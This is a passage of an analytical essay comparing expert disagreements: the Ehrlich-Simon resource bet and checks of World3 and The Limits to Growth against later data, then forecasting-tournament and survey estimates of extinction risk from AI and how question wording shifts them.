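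But their figures do not show that metals have become steadily scarcer. The 99 periods overlap heavily, and the data contain only about ten separate decades. The series also ends during a commodity boom. Kiel and colleagues report an earlier study by David McClintick and Ross Emmett, which found that Simon would have won the bet in five of the twentieth century's ten decades, by large margins, and would also have won a single bet over the whole century.

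The terms of the bet explain much of the apparent conflict between these results. Each new bet puts equal sums into the five metals, which favors whoever bets on a rise. Suppose that copper doubles in price and tin halves in one decade, and that both return to their old prices in the next. Someone who puts $100 into each metal at the start of each decade turns $200 into $250 both times. Ehrlich would win both bets, with a gain of 25% each time, although neither metal costs more after twenty years than it did at the start.

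The answer also depends on the measure of price. Simon liked to compare the price of a metal with wages. Wages rose much faster than consumer prices over the twentieth century, so a metal whose real price stayed the same took far fewer hours of work to buy by the end. Simon wins easily on this measure. It shows that people can afford more metal, but not whether the metal has become harder to find and extract.

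Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objected that both men had chosen a poor test, because prices reflect how scarce one resource is relative to others and reveal little about absolute scarcity. If he is right, the high prices of 2008 support Ehrlich no more than the low prices of 1990 support Simon. The MIT team's chromium simulation is another reason to doubt that ten years of prices can reveal a distant shortage. But Ehrlich could hardly use this defense, because he had accepted price as the measure and expected prices to rise within ten years.

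The two sides never agreed on a second bet. In 1995 Simon refused a counteroffer from Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider to bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature and carbon dioxide. Ehrlich and Schneider would have won on at least those two. Simon objected that most of the trends described the environment, whereas he had made claims about human welfare. This was consistent with what he had always argued, but it also meant that he would not bet on damage that has no market price. *Care to Wager Again?* examines the history of the counteroffer.

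Other people made similar bets. Resilience's *Lucky economists, unlucky scientists?* recounts that in 2005 the energy analyst Matthew Simmons bet the journalist John Tierney $5,000 that oil would cost $200 a barrel in 2010. Simmons lost, as oil cost around $80. But Donella Meadows described a $100 bet on climate that the pessimist won. The climatologist James Hansen beat a skeptic named Ellsaesser when 1990 turned out to be the warmest year on record. Ellsaesser said that Hansen had "lucked out" and that his own opinion had not changed. Ehrlich's defenders similarly said that Simon had been lucky.

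### World3 against the data since 1970

Researchers have also compared World3 with what happened after its publication. Turner's 2008 study compared eight of the model's outputs with data from 1970 to 2000. He left out earlier years because the modelers had used them to tune the model. He considered the standard run and two others from the 1972 book. The "comprehensive technology" run adds almost unlimited resources, recycling, pollution control and better harvests. In the "stabilized world" run, people also have smaller families and deliberately limit industrial output.

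The standard run came closest, with industrial output per person within 15% of the observed figure in 2000. The technology run expected far too much growth in health and education services, and the stabilized run underestimated population by about 25%. Some of the standard run's success was accidental. Its total population was about right because birth and death rates both fell faster than in the model, and the two errors canceled out.

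Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, extended the comparison to 2010 and again concluded that the standard run fit best. But his figures for nonrenewable resources depended on how much fossil fuel the ground originally held, and published estimates ranged from 60,000 to 150,000 exajoules of energy. The data follow the standard run if the low estimate is used and the technology run if the high one is. Because resource depletion causes the collapse in the standard run, the comparison was least reliable on the variable that mattered most. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, also noted that World3's assumptions about resources and pollution are hard to test with available data.

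Turner's 2014 paper also gave a date of about 2015, when industrial output per person begins to fall sharply in the standard run. To test this, Quiggin (2015) asked in *Is global collapse imminent?* whether anyone would back Turner by predicting a fall of at least 5% in world industrial output per person in or about 2015, followed by a steep decline. Several readers of his blog thought it unfair to hold a forty-year-old model to a single year. They had a point about the model, whose authors never meant it to predict exact dates, but Turner had used the word "imminent" in his title. No such fall occurred. Output per person dropped in 2020 because of the pandemic, then recovered.

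Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, used the 2004 version of World3 and added the run with doubled resources. For each of ten variables, she identified the run closest to the data, allowing ties. The technology run was closest for seven, the doubled-resources run for six, the standard run for four and the stabilized run for three. The two best-fitting runs end differently in this version. The technology run, which assumes even faster progress than it did in 1972, ends in a moderate decline, while the doubled-resources run ends in a collapse from pollution. Herrington left open whether there will be a collapse, and explained in an article for the Club of Rome that for several variables the runs diverge only after 2020.

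In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues used a computer to adjust up to 35 of the model's settings until its output matched eight series of data as closely as possible. The resulting run had 18% less total error than the standard run, but it still showed a collapse between 2024 and 2030 because resources ran short. Settings chosen to fit the data do not necessarily describe how the world works. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116, which is hard to believe, and the share of working-age people in the labor force rose from 75% to 102%, which is impossible.

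| Comparison | Data up to | Version of World3 | Closest run | How that run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, 2008 | 2000 | Original | Standard | Collapse from depletion |
| Turner, 2014 | 2010 | Original | Standard | Collapse from depletion |
| Herrington | About 2019 | 2004 | Technology; doubled resources | Moderate decline; collapse from pollution |
| Nebel and colleagues | About 2021 | 2004, refitted | Refitted run | Collapse from depletion |

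Nebel and colleagues also saw possible signs of a turning point. An index of human welfare began to fall in 2019, and the death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964. Both changes coincided with the pandemic, which World3 does not represent, and both have since reversed. They found slower growth in industrial production but no visible turning point.

### Why a good fit says little about collapse

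Until about 2020, the runs that end in collapse look much like the runs that don't. In Herrington's comparison, industrial output per person differed from the data by 1% to 7% in the standard run, depending on the measure, and by 3% to 9% in both the technology run and the doubled-resources run. She treated errors of up to 20% as acceptable. Because the gaps between the runs are so small, the data are about equally likely under each of them, which means the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

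In World3, extracting resources takes only 5% of industrial capital until about half of the original stock is gone. The share then rises steeply, reaching half of all capital when 30% of the stock remains. This rise causes the industrial collapse in the standard run. The world did not reach the point where the share rises in the twentieth century, so a good match with those years cannot show whether the modeled rise is realistic. Nebel and colleagues accept a similar limit, writing that the model's relationships hold only while its curves are rising, because people would reorganize the economy during a collapse.

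None of these comparisons included the economists' forecast. In every run that Turner, Herrington, and Nebel and colleagues tested, industrial growth ends before 2100. A fairer test would add a simple projection in which output per person keeps growing, perhaps more slowly as countries become richer. That projection might fit the data just as well. Without it, the studies can show which version of World3 fits best, but not whether World3 fits better than the alternatives.

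Some critics who called the model arbitrary had shown that changing three industrial settings by 10% from 1970 onwards greatly altered the results. When Turner repeated the experiment, the collapse came later but still happened. He added that an oversensitive model could hardly have followed so many data series for forty years. This is a good defense against the charge that World3 can produce any result. It does not help much against an economist's complaint that the equations leave out the responses that would prevent a collapse, because changing the settings does not change the equations.

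### Where each side claims to have been right

Economists and their admirers usually cite the famines that did not happen and the metals that became cheaper. On the questions Ehrlich had agreed to answer by 1980 or 1990, the evidence conclusively favors the economists. The modelers' defenders cite the match between the forecast and observed curves. The University of Melbourne's *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, a page presenting Turner's work, called the book's forecasts "accurate, 40 years on". That fairly describes several trends up to 2010, but the forecast that made the book famous is of a collapse after that date. Both claims can be true, because low tin prices in 1990 do not rule out a collapse in 2040.

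Economists did less well on pollution. Herrington points out that Solow expected scarcity to increase public demand for taxes on scarce resources, and that governments still subsidize fossil fuels heavily. The estimate she cites, 6.5% of world output, is open to dispute because most of it is environmental damage that users do not pay for, and only a small part is cash. But unpaid damage is the problem that economists had said taxes should solve. Substitution worked well for materials that had a price, but much less well for the atmosphere, which was unpriced.

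According to Herrington, Randers, one of the modelers, conceded in 2000 that fossil fuels had proved more plentiful than the standard run assumed, and he now expected greenhouse gases to end growth instead. An economist could complain that whenever one limit fails to appear, the modelers find another. The modelers can reply that the 1972 book already included the doubled-resources run, so Randers did not invent the danger afterwards.

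It is still too early to know whether industry and population will decline within a century of 1972. The next few years will provide a better test than the last fifty, because the runs have begun to diverge. In the run by Nebel and colleagues, collapse begins by 2030, and both of Herrington's best-fitting runs show growth stopping by the early 2030s. If industrial output per person is still rising steadily in 2035, all of these runs will have been wrong about the timing. That would not disprove the book's main warning, which was that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, by 2072.

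## Did training and method decide who believed what in the 1970s?

No one could tell from the evidence available in the 1970s whether growth would continue or eventually end in collapse, so both sides had to rely on assumptions. If those assumptions came from their professions, then each profession's methods should have favored the answer its members gave, a person's field should have predicted their opinion, and later events should have changed few minds.

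### What each modeling school leaves out

Donella Meadows thought every modeling school, including her own, had biases. In *The Unavoidable A Priori*, an essay she presented in 1976 and published in 1980, she compared four ways of modeling society and argued that a school's assumptions affect which problems its members notice. Members learn these assumptions along with the technique and seldom think about them afterwards.

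One of her examples was the energy problem of the 1970s. A system dynamicist, trained to look for causes inside a system, would explain it by shrinking reserves, prices that were too low and rising material expectations. Econometricians, who use statistics to measure economic relationships, would be more likely to treat the Arab oil embargo as an outside shock and estimate its effects.

The other two schools have narrower uses. Input-output analysis starts from a table of what each industry bought from every other industry in one year. It can show that making more cars requires more steel, and that delivering the steel requires more railroad cars, which need steel too. Optimization searches many possible choices for the best one, such as the cheapest way to run an oil refinery.

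| School | What it represents well | What it leaves out or handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| System dynamics | Feedback, delay and long-run patterns | Distribution between groups; short-run pressures; exact figures; much of social science |
| Econometrics | Short-run changes in well-recorded economic quantities | Motives and other unmeasured causes; long delays; conditions without precedent in the data |
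| Input-output analysis | Links among many industries in a given year | Delays; new techniques; the reasons for decisions |
| Optimization | The best way to reach a stated goal | Problems without a clear goal; how society works, which it borrows from another school |

World3 has one of these gaps, because it treats the world as a single unit without rich and poor countries. Gordon considered this a fundamental defect. System dynamicists prefer small, simple models, and each region or social class they add makes a model larger. Meadows admitted that this preference can make them overlook questions of distribution.

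Her contrast between system dynamics and econometrics fits the dispute over growth less well. She described econometricians as people who regard the distant future as out of reach, though she acknowledged that she knew the other methods mainly from theory. But Solow and Stiglitz had argued from growth theory, which uses an infinite time horizon, and not from short-run statistics. One of her own examples of optimization was a model in which the economist Nordhaus planned American energy supplies over two centuries, from 1970 to 2170.

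### Two fields that disagreed about evidence

The essay's most useful point is that the two schools test models differently. Econometricians calculate how closely a model's output matches historical data. System dynamicists ask whether each relationship in the model corresponds to something real, whether the model reproduces the general pattern of the past, and whether it behaves sensibly under extreme conditions. Meadows guessed that econometricians spend 5% of their time on a model's structure and 95% on estimating its numbers, and that system dynamicists do the reverse.

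She reprinted a discussion from the early 1960s in which a participant named Howard asked Forrester why he could not simply plot predicted sales against actual sales. Forrester answered that two identical models with different random disturbances soon diverge, so a fair test should compare general characteristics such as stability. Howard objected that Forrester's claim of similarity between a simulated history and the real one had "no content" unless somebody measured the similarity. Forrester replied that medicine, law and engineering have no such measure either.

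This kind of disagreement is harder to resolve than a difference in priors. The driver and the mechanic moved closer together as they saw more signs because they agreed on what the warning light meant. Suppose instead that two people both start at 20%, but one gives an observation a likelihood ratio of 10 and the other gives it a ratio of 1. The first moves to 71% and the second stays at 20%. More observations of the same kind will push them further apart, although neither is ignoring the evidence by their own standards. A field can therefore give its members a view of what counts as evidence, as well as a prior.

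Meadows could not imagine how anyone would mix the two philosophies in one model, and expected the hostility to continue. Moxnes (2007) was more hopeful, arguing in *The unavoidable a priori, revisited, or deriving the principles of SD* that for an important class of problems, system dynamics is consistent with Bayesian statistics and with optimization under uncertainty. If he is right, the two schools differ more by habit than by logic.

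### How the Sussex group got a different future from World3

In 1973 thirteen researchers at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit published a critique of the MIT study. The critique appeared in the United States as *Models of Doom*, and *American Scientist* called it the most carefully argued rebuttal. The Meadowses had visited Sussex in July 1972 and shared their technical reports, so the critics could run the model with their own assumptions.

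Their main change was to technology. Sjøvaag writes in *From The Limits to Growth to 2052* that they replaced the fixed stock of resources with one that grew exponentially. They also argued that continuing agricultural progress would push any physical limit on food beyond the period the model covers. MacNeil (2025) reports in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* that technical progress in every sector postponed the catastrophes indefinitely.

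This change greatly affects how long the supply lasts. If the remaining stock grows by a rate g each year while use grows by r, the stock lasts as long as a fixed stock would if use grew by only r − g. With use growing by 4% a year, the standard run's 250-year supply lasts 60 years without technical progress (g = 0), 90 years if g is 2%, and the full 250 years if g is 4%. If g is 4.4% or more, it never runs out. The Sussex team recognized that improvements had to keep pace with growth in population and consumption. Sjøvaag quotes the economist Richard Lecomber's judgment that this showed only that endless growth was logically conceivable, not that it was likely or even possible in practice.

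The critics also attacked the data, a charge that eoinaldo's *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom* sums up as "Malthus in, Malthus out". Sam Cole found that Forrester's earlier model, World2, seemed to contain only two real figures, the world's population in 1900 and in 1970. World3 had about three times as many equations, but he thought its data were no better. When Cole and Robert Curnow started the model in 1850 instead of 1900, it produced a collapse by 1970.

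The 1850 test is a fair challenge, although it requires starting values for a year with very poor records. Cole and Curnow also ran the models backwards and got absurd histories, but this is weaker evidence against the models. Many models that forecast sensibly fail in reverse because small errors grow when they are run backwards. A hot cup of coffee and a lukewarm one both cool to room temperature, so a tiny error in the final temperature produces a huge error in the calculated starting temperature.

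Nordhaus similarly attacked World2 in the *Economic Journal* in 1973. He complained that Forrester had not tested the model's relationships against data and that changing a few of them transformed the outcome. Forrester and his colleagues replied that Nordhaus had misunderstood the model by judging its parts separately.

When the Sussex critics ran World3 with inputs they considered reasonable, it produced the future they expected, so system dynamics did not force its users to predict collapse. Growth theory is equally flexible, since its production function implies decline when substitution is hard enough. The demographer Keyfitz (1977) observed in *Understanding World Models* that computer models of the world gave results ranging from mass starvation to universal prosperity. But each method made one answer easier to reach. A system dynamicist had to add technical progress on purpose, while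 an economist could include it with a single growth rate in an equation.

### The MIT team's reply

The American edition of *Models of Doom* included a reply from the MIT team, which MacNeil quotes. The modelers accused Sussex of attacking "the straw man of perfection" when society needed the best model available at the time. They found it unsurprising that adding "exponential technologies" to a model allowed exponential growth to continue. In their view, technology depends on social decisions, comes in jumps, arrives late and often does harm. They would not treat it as a free and purely beneficial force that could push back physical limits forever.

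The modelers ended by tracing the dispute to two views of humanity. In one, humans are special, and their intelligence entitles them to use the rest of nature for their own purposes. In the other, humans are one species among many, sustained and constrained by natural processes like all the others. The modelers saw no objective way to choose between the two, and thought either side could find support for its view in the same world.

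This was close to an admission that evidence could not settle the matter. But it described a moral outlook, which people may form long before they enter a profession. It also made the Sussex team sound more extreme than it was. Most of its members accepted that physical limits exist and doubted only that they were so near. Marie Jahoda, who chaired the project, warned readers not to conclude that they could relax.

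MacNeil, who is much more critical of Sussex than of MIT, points out that the Sussex researchers demanded precise data on pollution but took continuing technical progress on faith. They were inconsistent, but technical progress did have a long record by 1973, while hardly anyone had measured pollution on a global scale. Still, their assumption that progress would continue at whatever rate growth required was doubtful.

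### Critics who were not economists

The Sussex team came from several disciplines, so a simple contest between economists and scientists cannot explain why its members agreed. Jahoda was a social psychologist, Cole a mathematical physicist, Curnow a mathematician and Harvey Simmons a political scientist. Christopher Freeman was an economist, and Keith Pavitt had studied engineering before he turned to economics.

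They did work for the same unit, which studied science and technology, and people who spend their careers studying invention may well expect more of it. That would still be a professional prior, but it would come from their subject rather than their degrees. The critique was the unit's first book, and MacNeil argues that the debate in turn helped shape the habits of later research on innovation.

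Other critics came from the natural sciences, which had people on both sides. Philip Abelson, a physicist who edited *Science*, spoke at the launch of *The Limits to Growth*. The Club of Rome's *How to change the paradigm* (2023) reports that he called pollution a "problem of poor housekeeping" and expected it to fall because companies were already working on it. Herman Kahn, who predicted two centuries of growing wealth in *The Next 200 Years* (1976), had also trained in physics.

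Opinion was more uniform among system dynamicists. Lofdahl's *On the Confounding of Overshoot and Collapse Predictions by Economic Dynamics* describes a session at the field's international conference in 2001. When someone asked who believed that the earth was in the middle of an overshoot and collapse, almost everyone in the audience raised a hand. When asked who was taking this into account in daily life, almost everyone lowered it. A show of hands after a talk on *The Limits to Growth* is not a careful survey, and social pressure may have played a part, but a room full of economists would hardly have voted the same way.

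We can't tell from the vote whether the field persuaded these people or attracted people who already thought this way. Meadows noted that engineers, industrial managers and physical scientists dominated the field, which suggests some selection. John Sterman, who teaches system dynamics at MIT, emphasized the effect of the training. He wrote in *All Models Are Wrong* that, as a worldview, system dynamics "shapes every aspect of the way I experience the world".

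### Economists who expected limits

A few prominent economists disagreed with their profession, though not all for the same reason. Kenneth Boulding compared the earth to a spaceship in a 1966 essay. He wrote that a "cowboy economy" measures success by how much it produces and consumes, whereas the crew of a spaceship should try to live well on as little material as possible. E. J. Mishan of the London School of Economics complained in *The Costs of Economic Growth* (1967) about noise, traffic and spoiled countryside. He mainly argued that further growth was not worth its costs, not that it would have to stop.

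Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen of Vanderbilt University based his case on physics. By the second law of thermodynamics, energy tends to spread out into forms that can do no more work. Burning coal turns a concentrated fuel into waste heat that nobody can burn again. He thought something similar happens to materials, because wear scatters metal in tiny amounts that are too costly to collect. In his view, every economy was using up a stock it could not renew.

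Georgescu-Roegen's former student Herman Daly proposed a steady-state economy, in which population and capital stay constant and the flow of materials is as small as possible. This resembled the stable state that *The Limits to Growth* recommended. Georgescu-Roegen rejected even a steady state as a permanent solution, since it would still use up ores and fuels.

Education may explain some of these exceptions. Georgescu-Roegen trained in mathematics and statistics before he became an economist, and Boulding began at Oxford as a chemistry student. But Mishan was a conventional welfare economist who wrote a textbook on cost-benefit analysis, and Daly had learned the same growth theory as his opponents. Economic training evidently did not stop people from believing in limits. Four well-known dissenters do not show how common the belief was, but the hostile reception of the MIT study suggests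 that it was rare.

Georgescu-Roegen also suggested in 1975, according to MacNeil, that the MIT study irritated economists because it looked like econometrics but didn't meet the field's standards. If he was right, part of the quarrel was a defense of professional standards rather than a disagreement about the planet.

### Can machines replace the materials they are made of?

Georgescu-Roegen's most technical criticism concerned the production function of Solow and Stiglitz, in which enough capital can make up for almost any loss of resources. He called this a "conjuring trick". Machines are made of materials and take energy to build and run. An economy that accumulates capital to save resources therefore uses up resources in building it.

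He also distinguished materials from the workers and tools that transform them. Daly illustrated this with baking, where a better oven and a more careful cook may waste less flour but cannot make a bigger cake from fewer ingredients.

This objection refutes the equation if output is measured in tons, since a product cannot weigh more than the materials in it. But output in growth theory means value, and engineers can sometimes create more value with less material, for instance by designing a lighter engine with the same power. Still, the equation sets no minimum on materials, which is hard to accept for food, since a person needs about 2,000 calories a day however efficient farming becomes.

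Daly again put the objection to Solow and Stiglitz in *Ecological Economics* in 1997, three years after Georgescu-Roegen's death. Stiglitz answered that economists write models that run to infinity without taking the infinite part seriously. He had wanted to know whether growth could continue for another fifty or sixty years, and he said more precise machines could reduce waste in that time. Solow replied that the second law had no practical importance on that timescale, and that people could often replace exhaustible resources with renewable ones. Daly thought they had avoided his question, because replacing one resource with another does not show that capital can replace resources in general.

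In his answer, Stiglitz gave up the most literal reading of the 1974 results, but even sixty years of growth would contradict the standard run. Daly was right about the equation's extreme values, but his argument did little to show how near the limits were. Both sides understood the mathematics, yet their positions barely changed.

### Did anyone change their mind?

The MIT team became more worried. In *Beyond the Limits* (1992), the Meadowses and Randers reran World3 with small changes and concluded that humanity was already using some resources, and emitting some pollutants, faster than the planet could sustain. They partly conceded on method, since technologies in several of the new runs improved in response to need, after a delay and at a cost. They also described the agreement between governments to protect the ozone layer as a case of people turning back from overshoot. But The Club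 of Rome reports that Donella Meadows thought the world lacked an alternative vision, not evidence, so more data would hardly have settled the matter for her.

Nordhaus reviewed the book in "Lethal Model 2" (1992) and kept to his earlier verdict. But he had taken up one of the modelers' worries, and had been studying carbon dioxide since the mid-1970s. He now estimated that scarce resources, pollution and global warming would slow economic growth by a few tenths of a percentage point a year. He measured the danger of warming with economists' usual tools and found it manageable. According to eoinaldo, he put its cost in the middle of the twenty-first century at between 0 and 2% of world income.

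Solow moved a little. He later recalled thinking the message of *The Limits to Growth* was "mostly hot air" and said he had not changed his mind, but he also came to feel that resource-intensive growth in China and India might have changed the situation. Gordon moved further away from the modelers. In 1972 he thought the book's general thrust deserved serious attention, but four years later he found its scientific foundations even weaker. The Club of Rome itself changed quickly. According to press accounts Gordon read, at its 1976 meeting the Club rejected the idea of insurmountable physical limits and gave far more attention to relations between rich and poor countries.

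Ehrlich had more reason than any of them to reconsider, since events had contradicted both his famine forecast and his bet on metals. He paid Simon, then compared him to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that all is going well. In 2009 he and Anne Ehrlich wrote that the most serious flaw of *The Population Bomb* may have been that it was too optimistic about the future.

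The modelers and their critics could reasonably keep their opinions in 1992, because the collapse they disagreed about was predicted for the next century. Ehrlich became more pessimistic even though his forecasts had already failed.

Simon is the clearest case of someone who changed his mind. The historian Paul Sabin recounts in *The Bet* (2013) that in the late 1960s Simon regarded population growth as a grave danger and worked on ways to promote birth control. He then read studies, including work by the economist Simon Kuznets, that found no clear tendency for incomes to rise more slowly in countries where population grew faster. He gave up his old view and became the best-known optimist in the country. Evidence from economists persuaded him, but an ecologist might have thought it irrelevant because it covered a period before any limit had been reached.

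### Politics as a rival explanation

Political values could explain the split as well as professional training does. Sabin places the 1980 bet between Ehrlich and Simon in the context of that year's presidential election. President Carter's administration had just published a report warning of a more crowded and polluted world by 2000, while Ronald Reagan campaigned against talk of limits. In Sabin's account, the two men became champions of two political camps, and their quarrel helped make environmental policy a partisan issue. He treats the bet as a conflict over values, which metal prices could not settle.

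In 1972 the parties had not yet lined up in this way, and being on the left or right predicted a person's opinion of the study rather badly. The Club of Rome recalls that Elliot Richardson, a member of President Nixon's cabinet, called the study too thoughtful and thorough to underestimate. The Dutch socialist Sicco Mansholt took up its message, and the French Communist leader Georges Marchais attacked him for it. The critics at Sussex wanted more growth for poor countries, while Kahn defended capitalism.

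Views about inequality explain who believed what better than training and method do. Élodie Vieille Blanchard, a historian of the debate, treats the rival world models as expressions of different visions of society as well as technical exercises, and MacNeil cites her view that calling the MIT team Malthusian oversimplifies their position. A model from the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina supports her reading. Its builders thought the main obstacles to a decent life were political, and they designed the model to find out how soon each region could meet everyone's basic needs. They used computer simulation, as the MIT team had, and stated their values openly.

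Among the economists, though, profession predicted opinion better than politics did. Solow had worked for President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, Beckerman had advised a Labour government in Britain, and Simon strongly favored free markets. They would have disagreed about taxes and the role of the state, but all three rejected the forecast of collapse for much the same reasons.

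## How far apart are the groups on AI extinction risk?

Economists and ecologists in the 1970s rarely gave a numerical probability of collapse, so their opinions survive mainly in reviews and speeches. In the AI dispute, thousands of people have given numerical estimates. In the best comparison, the typical AI expert thought extinction about eight times as likely as the typical superforecaster did, but people within each group disagreed by much more than that.

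### How the 2022 tournament worked

The best comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, because superforecasters and experts answered the same questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute held it between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The organizers recruited experts by contacting groups that study existential risk, university departments and research laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. They then chose among the applicants by background. The experts included 32 specialists in AI, 15 people who studied existential risk in general, and 33 specialists in biological, nuclear or climate risk.

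After debating in mixed teams, participants also read another team's reasoning. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, a slightly looser definition than the death of every human.

The organizers could not easily reward accurate forecasts of extinction, since nobody could collect a prize if it happened, and 2100 is too far away to pay people for predicting survival. Instead, they paid participants for accurate short-run forecasts, for explanations that others found persuasive, and for correctly guessing what other participants would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. These payments gave participants a reason to understand the other side, but no direct reason to be right about extinction.

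### What the two sides estimated

The figures below are medians, so half of each group gave a lower answer and half a higher one. The organizers also asked members of the public these questions.

| Extinction through AI by | Superforecasters | AI experts | General public | AI experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.001% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1% | 37 |
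| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 8 |

For 2050 and 2100, the public's answers were close to the AI experts' answers. The superforecasters were the unusual group, so an explanation of the gap has to cover why their estimates were so low as well as why the experts' were higher.

The eightfold gap is smaller than it sounds, because a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 would move someone from 0.38% to 3%. The warning light in the car example had a ratio of 10. Both groups also thought survival far more likely than extinction, so events may never show which of them was right. A 3% risk of extinction means a 97% chance of survival, and a 0.38% risk means a 99.62% chance. If people are still alive in 2100, the likelihood ratio in favor of the superforecasters will be only 1.03.

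### Months of argument changed few minds

The organizers hoped that experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute skill with probabilities, and the two groups' views would converge. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that after four months of discussion "neither side materially moved the other's views".

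They argue that this would be puzzling if the participants had updated methodically on evidence, as the rule for combining odds requires. It is less puzzling if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, especially when nobody will check their forecasts for decades. In support, Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme answers about the distant future but not the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

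The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects the danger to come from much more powerful systems will give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. The second is stronger evidence, because these participants had spent months hearing other people's opinions and had a financial reason to guess them correctly.

The debate may also have been too shallow to persuade anyone. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was already worried about AI, recalled that the organizers asked participants to focus on at least 15 of the 59 questions and encouraged them to cover more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few points that divided the two sides, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the small fraction of participants he dealt with.

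### What AI researchers say in surveys

The tournament's AI experts may not have been typical of their field. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many had regarded AI as a leading danger for years. Surveys reach many more AI researchers, most of whom do not work on risk.

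The 38% figure mentioned at the start comes from the largest of these extinction surveys, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Grace, Stewart and colleagues looked up people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. In October 2023 they emailed invitations to 18,459 working addresses, offering $50 for taking part. They described the subject only vaguely, so that people worried about AI would not be more likely to respond. They received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate.

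They then asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. In the general version, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is broader than the tournament's question because it includes outcomes in which large numbers of people survive but lose all control over their future.

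*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the next round of the surveys that AI Impacts, a research project, has run since 2016. AI Impacts questioned researchers in December 2024 and published their answers in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (10%). It analyzed 1,580 of these after excluding responses from people it had invited by mistake. A Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the main results.

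| Survey | What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
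| 2024 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Part of 1,489 | 10% | 18.3% |

These medians are not far from the 3% estimate of the tournament's AI experts, especially since the survey questions cover disempowerment as well as extinction. So the experts' ties to effective altruism probably explain only part of the gap between their estimate and the superforecasters'.

Researchers may have become more worried since December 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In the 2024 survey, 34% said a slower pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and another 34% preferred a faster one. However, the two surveys used different questions, and neither of these questions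 was about the probability of extinction.

### How wording and averaging change the figure

The median estimate was 10% among respondents asked about extinction caused by human inability to control AI, and 5% among those asked about extinction from AI advances of any kind. The first risk is part of the second, so it cannot be more likely. The narrower question also drew higher estimates in 2022. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the 2023 samples were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning loss of control probably brought a specific story to mind, which made extinction seem more likely.

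Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4% and left the median at 5%, so most of the people who feared an AI disaster seem to have expected it within a century. The format of the question mattered more. When respondents had to divide 100% among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, the mean for the worst outcome was only 9.0%. They were answering on the assumption that machines would outperform people at everything, which should have raised their estimates, but having to leave room for good outcomes may have lowered them.

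Portfolio mentions a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. This doesn't contradict the other surveys, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about false information or unemployment. But it does mean that a median of 5% need not imply that the typical researcher worries much about extinction.

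The tournament organizers found the largest effect of wording in their work with the public. As Grace and colleagues point out, college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower when the question included the odds of various rare events as examples. Many people apparently use "1%" or "2%" to mean "very unlikely" and do not distinguish those figures from one in a million. AI researchers know more mathematics than most people, but few practice estimating rare events, whereas superforecasters have a lot of experience with probabilities. Part of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from how they use small probabilities.

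The choice between median and mean matters too. Suppose that five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%. The median is 5%, but the 64% answer raises the mean to 16%. The real answers to the general question in 2023 had almost the same median and mean as in this example. A writer can therefore report the survey correctly and still make it sound more alarming by quoting the mean or more reassuring by quoting the median.

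The median can also mislead, because most people answer in round numbers. If the share of respondents who say 10% or more rises from slightly under half to slightly over half, the median can jump from 5% to 10% even though few people have changed their minds. Between 2023 and 2024 the median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points.

### The missing figure for economists

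A comparable figure for economists is hard to find. The most promising source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since 2025. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 60 economists, 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry and 97 staff of policy think tanks.

In May and June 2026 the panel answered questions about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. These numbers don't show how far apart the groups are on extinction, because they combine all the experts' answers and a catastrophe on this scale could leave billions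 of people alive. Economists made up only about a fifth of the panel, so they could all have answered far below the median, or far above it, without moving it much.

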